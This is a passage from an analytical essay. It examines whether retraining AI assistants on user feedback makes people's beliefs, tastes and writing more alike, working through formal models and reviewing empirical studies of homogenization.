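| 500 million | above 0.00004 | above 1 |

Training on pooled feedback is closer to averaging users' signals than to adding them, which is the right way to combine independent measurements. If 60 percent of users prefer short answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.41 whether a thousand people supplied the comparisons or a million. Under averaging, lock-in requires users to put more weight on the assistant's belief than on equally confident evidence of their own. Some people probably do, and the users in the study by Sharma and colleagues who addressed Claude as a divine authority are an extreme case. But this is a demanding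 condition for a whole population, and having more users doesn't make it easier to meet.

Qiu and colleagues caution in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and model abilities that don't come from human judgements, but don't settle how these interact with the loop.

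They are less convincing when they argue that personalization merely splits one big echo chamber into many small ones. With one user per model, lock-in requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$, so at least one of the user and the model has to trust the other more than itself. And if the small chambers did lock in, they would settle on different values, leaving the population more varied than one big chamber would.

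### From shared facts to personal tastes

In this model, agreement doesn't by itself indicate a problem, because users are all measuring the same thing and approach the same value even when trust is low. This reasoning doesn't apply to preferences, such as how long an answer should be, because they have no single correct value.

The equations are easy to adapt. Suppose each user is trying to work out her own ideal length $\mu_i$, and takes the assistant's habits as evidence of what a good answer looks like. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average ideal. For $G$ below 1, she ends up believing that her ideal is

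$$(1-G)\,\mu_i + G\,\bar\mu .$$

Suppose one person would naturally like 100 words, another would like 300, and the average is 200. With $G=0.5$, their preferences move to 150 and 250. The gap between any two users shrinks by the fraction $G$, so at $G=1$ or more it closes completely and everyone ends up wanting the same length. The threshold $G=1$ therefore separates partial convergence of tastes from total convergence, and a loop well below it could still remove half the variety in a population.

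### A hundred simulated people and an authority

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions taken from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people invite others to argue them out of a view. Another copy played an expert authority whose knowledge came from the group. In each round, the 100 copies consulted the authority and then updated their opinions. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1.

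The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for the young, whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was a disaster, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. On all four, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they began in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

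The loss of variety is consistent with the theorem, but the extreme results are not, because averaging a group split around 0.5 should produce something near 0.5. The extremes more probably came from the instructions, which described the authority as having expertise, told each agent not to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance. The authority also had to choose one existing opinion to pass on, so it couldn't offer a midpoint unless an agent already held one. In one exchange, an agent who thought Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride heard that her decision showed resilience, and immediately adopted that view. People rarely change their minds so easily on questions like these.

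The agents also had no source of new evidence, and they shared whatever leanings GPT-4.1 nano has. Running the simulation with an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions would show how much of the movement came from the feedback loop. As it stands, the simulation demonstrates that agents instructed to defer will converge. The paper's analysis of real ChatGPT conversations is separate and more relevant evidence.

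### When taste follows output

Wei and colleagues model tastes directly. The developer again trains each version on the drafts that users picked from the last one, but users' taste now drifts towards whatever the model produces. Two equations describe the loop:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

In the first equation, $p_t(x)$ is the probability that version $t$ produces output $x$. A share $s$ of the training data is users' picks, and the rest is reference data with distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$. The multiplier $H_t(x)$ is above 1 for outputs that users pick more often than average and below 1 for the others. In the second equation, $w_t$ is the users' taste, a list of weights on features such as warmth or formality. The average features of the new version's output are $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$, and $\beta$ is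 how fast taste follows them.

An output's reward $r(x)$ measures how well its features match the current taste. The chance that users pick a draft is proportional to $e^{\tau r(x)}$, where $\tau$ measures how choosy they are. With two drafts, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Suppose an assistant can write only warm or plain answers and starts with half of each. Users put weight 0.6 on warmth and 0.4 on plainness. With $\tau=5$, $\beta=0.1$, many drafts per question and no reference data, the loop runs like this:

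| Round | Warm answers | Taste for warm | Taste for plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The assistant's answers lose their variety long before users' preferences do. Users then see almost nothing but warm answers, so the weight they put on plainness eventually falls to zero. If they had started with a weight of 0.6 on plainness, the assistant would have ended up entirely plain.

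Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any output is a possible end point, where the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. Their "winner lock-in" theorem shows that an output will take over completely if it already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces, or seven eighths if the features of different outputs don't overlap, provided that users' taste is already close to it. This theorem doesn't establish the claim in the paper's summary that even a slight advantage eventually wins. The assistant with warm and plain answers starts well outside the guaranteed range and still locks in, so the theorem's conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

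Lock-in also applies only to features that users care about. If two outputs match on those features, users' choices won't favor either one, and both can survive. An assistant could converge on warmth and still vary in ways that don't affect users' choices.

### What reference data protects

Mixing in enough reference data removes the dependence on where the loop started. In the warm-and-plain example, suppose the reference data contains equal numbers of each kind:

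| Share of reference data | Warm answers, users start at 0.6 for warm | Warm answers, users start at 0.6 for plain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Half | 73% | 27% |
| Four fifths | 50% | 50% |

When half the data is reference data, neither style disappears, but the initial taste still determines which one dominates. When four fifths of it is reference data, both starting points lead to the same even mixture. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that if $s$ is small enough, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point.

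The theorem's condition for "small enough" is far stricter than necessary. At $\tau=5$, users' picks would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. At $\tau=1$, where users are much less choosy, the limit is still under 0.3 percent. The theorem shows that reference data can work, but a developer couldn't use it to decide how much reference data to buy.

In the experiments, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures in ten classes each round, and a simulated population selected 5,000 of them for training. When the population liked only airplanes, their share rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the population liked only cats. Making reference data half of the training set limited airplanes to around 50 percent, and making it nine tenths kept the ten classes nearly equal whichever taste the population started with.

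GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaved similarly with news topics. After ten rounds with simulated sports fans, sports stories made up more than 90 percent of its output. This test was less clean, because GPT-2 didn't reproduce an equal mix of topics even when it was trained only on that mix.

These simulated populations wanted only airplanes, cats or sports from the first round. Their taste also moved slowly ($\beta=0.01$), so after 20 rounds the starting taste still had at least 82 percent of the weight. The experiments therefore show a model narrowing to fit its users' taste, but they hardly test whether a model narrows that taste. When the researchers let taste adapt faster, at $\beta=0.3$, the collapse slowed. Early on, the generator was still producing all ten classes, and seeing them broadened the population's taste. An assistant with varied output could presumably broaden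 people's taste too.

A developer can also choose reference data to protect specific kinds of content. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 percent of the images each, and made those images expensive to collect. An evenly mixed reference set missed the target for all four classes, even when it made up half of the training data. A set consisting almost entirely of the protected classes met the target while making up only a third of the training data, but cost about 7 percent more. In GPT-2, the same method kept world news at 14 percent, just short of its 15 percent target. For an assistant, the developer would have to collect more writing in the styles that users' choices displace, and somebody would have to decide which styles to protect.

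### One taste for everybody

The model represents all users with a single list of preferences, $w_t$. It can therefore show outputs losing variety and a common taste drifting, but not users becoming more like one another. Wei and colleagues sketch an extension with several groups of users and leave open whether the groups' tastes would converge.

If the groups adapt at the same speed, one subtraction settles it. Both groups' tastes move towards the same average output, so that term cancels:

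$$w^{(1)}_{t+1}-w^{(2)}_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\left(w^{(1)}_t-w^{(2)}_t\right).$$

The difference between the two groups shrinks in every round, whatever the assistant produces. At $\beta=0.01$, it halves in 69 rounds. Reference data doesn't prevent this, because it only changes the output that both groups drift towards. An assistant could keep producing equal amounts of warm and plain writing while the people who used to love one and hate the other all became mildly fond of both.

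This convergence follows from assuming that only the assistant's output shapes people's taste. In reality, friends, books, temperament and work also shape it. The extension is still useful because it shows that protecting variety in a model's output needn't protect variety among its users.

### Writers with a style of their own

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, give every person a permanent anchor. Each writer has a preferred style $r_i$ that never changes and a current style $p_i$ that does. A style is a distribution over features such as word choices and sentence patterns. In each round, the current style moves part of the way towards a target:

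$$p_i^{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,p_i^t+\alpha\left[(1-k)\,r_i+k\,q^t\right].$$

Here $q^t$ is the assistant's style, $\alpha$ is the speed of adjustment, and $k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly writers conform to the assistant. The paper compares an assistant with a fixed style, a shared assistant retrained on everyone's writing, and personalized assistants. Each personalized assistant gets a share $\rho$ of its feedback from its own user and the rest from the population.

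With a fixed assistant, each writer settles at $(1-k)r_i+kq$. The gap between two writers shrinks to $1-k$ times the gap between their preferred styles. They reach the same style only if conformity is complete ($k=1$) or they already prefer the same style.

Retraining the shared assistant on everyone's writing doesn't change these gaps, provided that everyone conforms equally. It only moves the common style from wherever the developer put it to the average of the writers' own preferences. Personalization does change the gaps, which become

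$$\frac{1-k}{1-\rho k}$$

times the original. The table shows two writers who naturally use short sentences 20 and 80 percent of the time. The fixed assistant uses them 70 percent of the time, and $k$ is 0.5.

| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Shared, fixed style | 45% | 75% | 30 |
| Shared, retrained on both | 35% | 65% | 30 |
| Personalized, two thirds own feedback | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45 |
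| Personalized, all own feedback | 20% | 80% | 60 |

A fully personalized assistant ends up writing exactly as its user likes to write, so it no longer shifts her preferences. Hardt and colleagues find that full personalization also gives a platform the most power to change people. The two results are compatible because the personalized assistants here only imitate their users. A company that used the same knowledge of each person to steer her would get a different result.

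Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten style features and different levels of conformity. Their measure of variety started at about 0.175. It fell to 0.057 with a retrained shared assistant, to 0.095 with one whose feedback was two-thirds personal, and to 0.171 with a fully personalized one. This time, retraining reduced variety more than a fixed assistant did. An unusual fixed style spreads writers out when some follow it further than others, whereas a retrained style sits near the middle of the group.

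In every version, variety fell for about five rounds and then partly recovered, most strongly with personalization. The personalized assistants all start with the same style and learn their users' habits only later. A study that ran for just a few rounds would therefore overstate the permanent loss of variety.

### Why writers might conform too much

The strength of conformity is partly a choice. Standard prose is easier to read and may please reviewers, but a writer who adopts it gives up something of her own. Thejaswi and colleagues turn this into a game in which $b$ is the reward for matching the assistant's style, $c$ is the cost of abandoning one's own, and $\theta$ is the value of standing out from other writers. In the simplest case, where all writers have the same values and $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, each one chooses

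$$k=\frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c},\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad k=\frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

would be best for the group. The second $\theta$ appears because a distinctive writer also makes everyone else more distinctive by contrast, and she gets nothing for that. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $\theta=1$, writers go two thirds of the way to the assistant's style when half would be best. The paper calls the ratio between the best and the actual variety the price of monoculture, and here it is 2.25.

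If nobody values standing out, the ratio is 1 and convergence is useful standardization. The formulas also assume that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's. When two writers share a quirk, one can sometimes help the other stand out by conforming more. Even so, it seems true in general that people can each have good reasons to sound like the assistant and still regret that everybody does.

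### What if the preferred styles drift?

In the model, people's writing becomes more alike but their preferences don't change, because $r_i$ is fixed. A writer who uses short sentences 35 percent of the time would still rather use them 20 percent of the time. Over years, though, people may come to like the way they write.

Suppose each writer's preferred style moves 5 percent of the way towards her current writing in every round, and her writing adjusts quickly. With a shared assistant and $k=0.5$, the gap between two writers' preferences halves about every 27 rounds and eventually disappears. With two thirds personal feedback, it halves about every 55 rounds. Only the fully personalized assistant preserves the gap, because its users keep writing as they prefer. With this small change to the assumptions, the shared assistant eventually removes all the variety instead of permanently removing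 half, and partial personalization only delays the loss instead of remedying it.

### Telling the models apart

| | Qiu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Thejaswi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Beliefs about one shared fact | The output and a single common taste | Writing styles, while preferred styles stay fixed |
| Source of convergence | Confidence that the loop counts repeatedly | Users' picks, which retraining amplifies | The pull of a common style |
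| Role of personalization | Replaces one large loop with many small ones that lock in less easily | Not included | Keeps writers apart, completely if all feedback is their own |
| What prevents it | Low trust, or averaging users instead of adding them | Enough reference data, which protects the output only | Writers' attachment to their own styles |
| Prediction for data | Opinions stop responding to new evidence | Output narrows with each retraining, towards a winner that depends on the start | Variety drops quickly, recovers a little and levels off above zero |

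A fall in variety after people start using an assistant would fit all of these models, so it can't show which is closest to the truth. Their predictions differ much more about what happens when people stop using it.

In the lock-in model, each user keeps a separate record of her own measurements, so if her trust in the assistant fell to zero, she would return to her own, accurate estimate in a single round. In the writing model, she would drift back to her preferred style at speed $\alpha$. In the model of co-evolving tastes, she would stay where the assistant left her, because she has no earlier taste to go back to.

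Paying people to give up an assistant for a few months, and testing their opinions and unaided writing during that time, would show whether the assistant had changed their preferences or only their behavior. If their opinions and writing returned fully to what they were before they used the assistant, that would mean it had changed what they did without changing what they wanted. If they returned only partway, the remaining difference would estimate how far their preferences had moved, as long as a comparison group kept using the assistant over the same months.

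## Is there evidence that users are becoming more alike?

Two colleagues who draft their emails with the same assistant will probably send more similar emails than they used to. They may still write quite differently without it, want different things from it and vote for different parties. Most studies of whether AI makes people more alike measure only one of these things, so it helps to separate four claims:

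| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People's work is more alike when they use AI | A comparison of work done with and without AI |
| Their work is more alike even without AI | New tasks for people who have used AI and no longer have it |
| Their preferences or beliefs are more alike | The spread of tastes or opinions before and after, as well as the average |
| Retraining on users' data caused the change | A comparison with a model that the developer didn't retrain on users' data |

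### Work people do with AI

In an early experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write short stories with no help, with one AI-generated idea, or with up to five. Lee (2026) reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* that readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 percent more novel than the unaided ones. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were. The increase in similarity for the one-idea group was 10.7 percent of the range among unaided stories, and for the five-idea group it was 8.9 percent.

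Later studies mostly agree, though the effect is modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version of their work, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, work made with AI would have a higher similarity score than work made without it about 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip.

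Which part of the work people hand over to AI matters a good deal. In a preregistered experiment, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and others thought of their own metaphor before receiving suggestions for the explanation only. The researchers turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the other metaphors on the same topic in the same condition, so higher figures mean less variety.

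| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor, AI help with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggestions for the metaphor too | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The variety of metaphors fell clearly when AI suggested them, but hardly at all when people thought of their own. When the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, responses from people who had used AI only for the explanation were also more alike than responses from people without AI. These people had kept their own ideas but expressed them more similarly.

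Dong and Yakura also conclude that AI suggestions removed the extra variety that non-native speakers contribute, since the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. This conclusion is less certain because their test of whether the gap had changed was not statistically significant. They found that AI suggestions generally raised the creativity ratings of individual metaphors, so each writer has a reason to accept help that makes the group less varied. Thejaswi and colleagues describe the same conflict in their game between writers.

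Dong and Yakura also had language models play every participant in the experiment, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced only about three quarters as much variety as the people who worked without AI. Language models playing users are therefore a poor guide to how much variety real users would keep.

Using two assistants instead of one might reduce the problem. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with either ChatGPT or Claude, or with both. Average similarity between ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one assistant and none was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The two assistants also had different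 jobs; in argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked the logic. The experiment therefore can't show whether any benefit came from adding a second model or from dividing the work.

### When variety survives or grows

Several studies found no loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story ideas from ten different AI personas. Stories by people who received one of these ideas were more varied than unaided stories, and stories by people who received five were not detectably less varied. The sample was smaller than the original, so the second result is weak evidence of no effect.

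In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas were more varied after they talked to a model that asked them questions than before. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that changing the prompt can turn a loss of variety in essays into a gain with the same model. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, artists using AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't, and the group of people contributing them became more diverse over time. These results are compatible with the meta-analysis, since an average effect across many designs need not appear in every one.

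### Essays, articles and cultural style

Outside the laboratory, the answer depends on what researchers measure. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Other things changed in those years, including American law on race in admissions. But three controlled experiments found that using AI had the same effect, which makes ChatGPT a likely cause.

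*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of stylistic variety when language models rewrote people's texts. The main content survived, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. Variability also dropped sharply around ChatGPT's release in published texts, including news articles, academic papers and Reddit stories, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). These findings are compatible with the result for admissions essays, because a writer can use a wider vocabulary than before while the complexity of her writing moves closer to everyone else's.

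The convergence may also favour one culture. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, summarizes a study in which people in India and the United States wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indians' phrasing moved towards the Americans'. The AI also made descriptions of festivals such as Diwali generic. A measure of overall similarity wouldn't show that the Indian writers did more of the adjusting.

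All these changes could occur without any change in the people, because the AI wrote part of the text.

### Ideas after the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes randomized experiments in which some people saw strategies that a language model had written for generating ideas. They continued to produce more similar ideas in a later test without the model. Because the model was gone and the task was new, the simplest form of copying can't explain the result. A strategy can carry over because it applies to many tasks, whereas a specific idea may be useless for the next one.

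*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, while a comparison group never used it. Everyone worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. The ChatGPT group's improvement in creative performance disappeared once they stopped using it, but the similarity between their ideas persisted. A general trend is an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected both groups. But the groups were small enough that a few students with unusual ideas could have affected the result considerably.

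De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of carry-over in the few studies that tested it, but they call this evidence preliminary. They compare carry-over to fixation, a long-known effect in which seeing examples narrows the ideas people come up with afterwards. Any example can do this, including one from a textbook, but an assistant is unusual in how many people get their examples from it.

### Speech

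Written text is poor evidence about people's own habits because a chatbot may have produced it. Lee cites a finding that the 20 words AI favours most became more common in news articles in 26 of 34 languages, but journalists could have pasted those words from a chatbot. Spoken conversation is better evidence because it is much harder to paste a chatbot's words into it.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked in podcasts for words that GPT models favor, and have since extended the data to April 2026. To identify these words, they had GPT models edit human texts and scored each word by how much more often it appeared afterwards. "Delve" was at or near the top. To avoid scripted speech, they kept only conversations that a program judged to be spontaneous. The program had learned from human ratings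 based on signs such as hesitations and self-corrections. This left 824,634 episodes.

To allow for ordinary changes in word use, the researchers compared each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mix so that its frequency tracked the word's until ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared 44 percent more often than its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such increase, which counts against the explanation that the trend was already under way.

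The rise of "delve" then reversed. In the last months of the data, it was 15 percent less common than its control in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent less common in a sample of all categories. By then people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in most AI-associated words in unscripted speech, though not a significant one for "delve". That study has no equivalent of the synthetic control, so it can't rule out that these words were becoming popular anyway.

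Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the words were assigned at random, existing trends in word use can't explain the difference. Participants also couldn't have been repeating earlier descriptions, since the pictures were new. The experiment took place in one session, so it didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond that.

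This is strong evidence that chatbots can change how people speak, but weaker evidence that people are becoming more alike, because a rare word that becomes more common can add variety. Suppose 1 percent of podcast episodes contain "delve" and the share rises by 44 percent to 1.44 percent. The chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen episodes contains it then rises from about 2.0 to 2.8 percent. Variety would fall if the new words displaced others, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words ChatGPT avoids.

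### Preferences and beliefs

AI writing assistance can make people's opinions look more alike than they are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compares paragraphs that 1,501 people wrote with and without AI. More than 10,000 British adults rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing which were which. On most of these qualities, the AI-assisted writers and their opinions seemed more alike. For instance, the standard deviation of how confident the writers appeared fell from 24.1 to 20.5. The same people wrote both kinds of paragraph, so the difference came from the text and not from who wrote it.

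The writers nevertheless accepted the AI-assisted versions as reflecting their views. Adam Green, a neuroscientist who worked on the study of admissions essays, has noticed something similar in students who use AI to write about their lives. He told Design Observer (2026) that their understanding of their own life story is becoming homogenized. His claim goes further than the evidence, because a student may approve of a polished essay when she submits it and still tell her story differently to a friend a year later.

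Experiments that question people after they stop using the AI find lasting changes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot moved people's moral judgements in the direction it argued for, and the change lasted at least two weeks. 刘 reports that attitudes people picked up from an opinionated autocomplete program also lasted for weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds, in a longer trial where participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

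These people answered survey questions themselves, so they weren't just passing on text from a chatbot. The experiment on moral judgements also had a control group, which helps rule out changes that would have happened anyway. But it shows only that people's judgements shifted, not that people became more alike. Researchers with the individual ratings from persuasion trials could easily check whether the spread of opinions also shrank, and it would be useful if they routinely reported the result.

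A *Financial Times* test gives some reason to expect users' opinions to converge. In the test, described in Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, every major chatbot nudged users towards more moderate positions. If users followed these nudges, those at the extremes would move closer to everyone else. But the test compared chatbots' answers with existing survey responses and didn't measure anyone's opinions after a conversation.

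Studies of long-term use suggest that individual users' habits are stable. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that what they used it for and how they wrote to it changed very little. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds that people's requests to a chatbot become more like their own earlier requests over time. Users can settle into routines without becoming more like one another. Neither study measured beliefs, so users' beliefs may still be converging.

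### Did retraining cause it?

Even good evidence that users are becoming more alike wouldn't show that retraining was the cause. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, if writers all conform to a shared assistant to the same degree, it makes them more alike by the same amount whether or not its developer retrains it.

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem describes how a group and its assistant can lock in a shared belief, looked for an effect of retraining in WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share the data. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

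A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts on branches under general ones. Their main analysis covers the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as

$$D = 1-\frac{\log \mathbb E\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree, $u$ and $v$ are two randomly chosen mentions, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both.

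Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest branch containing both mentions in every pair is the whole tree, $D$ is 1. If that branch has 1,000 concepts, $D$ is 0.5, and if all mentions are of a single concept, $D$ is 0. The measure is very sensitive to repetition. If a tenth of all mentions are of one concept and the rest are unrelated, only one pair in a hundred is identical, but $D$ falls to 0.33. An election or a war that many people ask about at once could therefore lower $D$ considerably.

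The researchers then used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before the website switched to a new model version and another to diversity afterwards, and tested whether the slope changed at the switch. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new users, should change smoothly and leave no kink. A downward kink can occur even if diversity keeps rising, as long as it rises more slowly than before.

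| Test on value-laden concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trend in GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Overall trend in GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose |
| Slope at three version changes | Turned downwards each time |
| Heavy users followed across version changes | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The three kinks are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but they are not equally strong. The switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 produced a significant kink in all six combinations of measure and data tested. For the January 2024 version, three of the six results were not significant, and a fourth was slightly in the opposite direction.

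The analysis of individual users is more important because it follows the same people over time, so a change in who uses the website can't explain its results. It covers the most active 1 percent of users, and only 181 people contributed to the main result. All six tests pointed towards lower diversity after version changes, but only two were significant. Those two used secondary measures that sort concepts into the same broad topics, so they aren't really independent.

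Hicke and Tomlinson's data show why it is important to follow individual users. Simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of Copilot conversations in six months. Changes of this kind came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, and were about three times as large across the population as within individuals. The effect in WildChat is weakest in the analysis that guards against mistaking the arrival of new users for a change in existing ones.

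The kinks have other possible explanations. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract people who want to do them, or people may move certain work from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Each version also differs from the last in many ways besides any feedback in its training data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat conversations at all, and assume that these conversations resemble ChatGPT conversations in general. Hicke and Tomlinson cast doubt on that assumption, because WildChat's users look much more like Copilot's most active users than like its typical ones. Including the apparently automated conversations also strengthened the results, which counts against a theory about human beliefs.

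The measure tracks which subjects people bring up, so two users who argue opposite sides of the death penalty would count as similar. Users who agree about everything would still count as diverse if they asked about different subjects. $D$ could therefore fall because people had found a few favourite uses for the model, even if no one had changed their mind.

Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they haven't eliminated all confounders and don't know why diversity drops when versions change. They recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. Nobody appears to have repeated the kink test on a provider's own data. The Copilot study is large enough for such a test, but it covered what people use the assistant for, not the effect of new versions.

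University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. But the range has widened over the past three years, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), which covers the same analysis of 27 systems. The widening fits poorly with the idea that repeated retraining steadily narrows what chatbots offer. However, companies changed much else about their models in that time, so retraining on feedback could still have had a narrowing effect that other improvements outweighed.

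### Which claims hold up

Randomized experiments and a meta-analysis provide good evidence that people's work is more alike when they use AI. The average effect is small and largely depends on whether the AI supplies the ideas. There is some evidence, though less, that the work people do without AI is also becoming more alike. Words and ways of generating ideas carry over from AI use to unaided work, but the longest experiment followed only 61 students for about a month, and the best evidence on speech shows a common shift in vocabulary that has partly reversed.

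There isn't yet good evidence that ordinary use is making people's preferences or beliefs more alike. Chatbots can change both, but the experiments have mostly measured how much people changed, not how much they differed from each other afterward. The evidence is weakest for the claim that retraining on users' data is making them more alike. That claim depends on kinks in one dataset, and the kinks largely fade when researchers follow the same people over time.

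## Does competition between AI providers limit this power or divide the population?

Someone who dislikes how ChatGPT has changed can switch to Claude or Gemini, which should limit what any one company can do to its users. In the paper that introduced performative power ($P$, the largest average change a platform could cause), Hardt and colleagues calculate how strong this limit is under ideal conditions.

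### What the theory predicts

Their result for two firms uses strategic classification, a model in which people adapt to win a favourable decision. The firms offer perfect substitutes, each person chooses the firm that treats her better, and neither firm will adopt a rule that loses it money. At a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same rule and neither could gain by changing its rule alone, each firm's $P$ is zero.

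Suppose two video platforms pay creators equally well and recommend only videos of at least ten minutes, the shortest length at which either platform breaks even. If one platform raises its minimum to 13, creators move to the other and keep making ten-minute videos. If it lowers the minimum to seven, it loses money, so the theorem excludes that action. None of the remaining actions changes the videos creators make. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of an identical product are enough to push the price down to cost.

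The platforms still have some influence when $P$ is zero. A creator who would rather make eight-minute videos makes ten-minute ones because both platforms require it. A platform whose investors would cover its losses could lower the minimum, which would change what creators make.

For larger markets, Hardt and colleagues assume that each participant picks one of $C$ firms at random, so each firm has $1/C$ of a monopoly's influence. All the firms have the same goal, such as accurate prediction, and each takes into account its own effect on people. In the example of programmers who come to like brief answers, a monopoly would exaggerate its forecast because that makes the programmers easier to predict.

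| Equal firms | Forecast each firm makes | Programmers who then prefer brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Very many | 75% | 75% |

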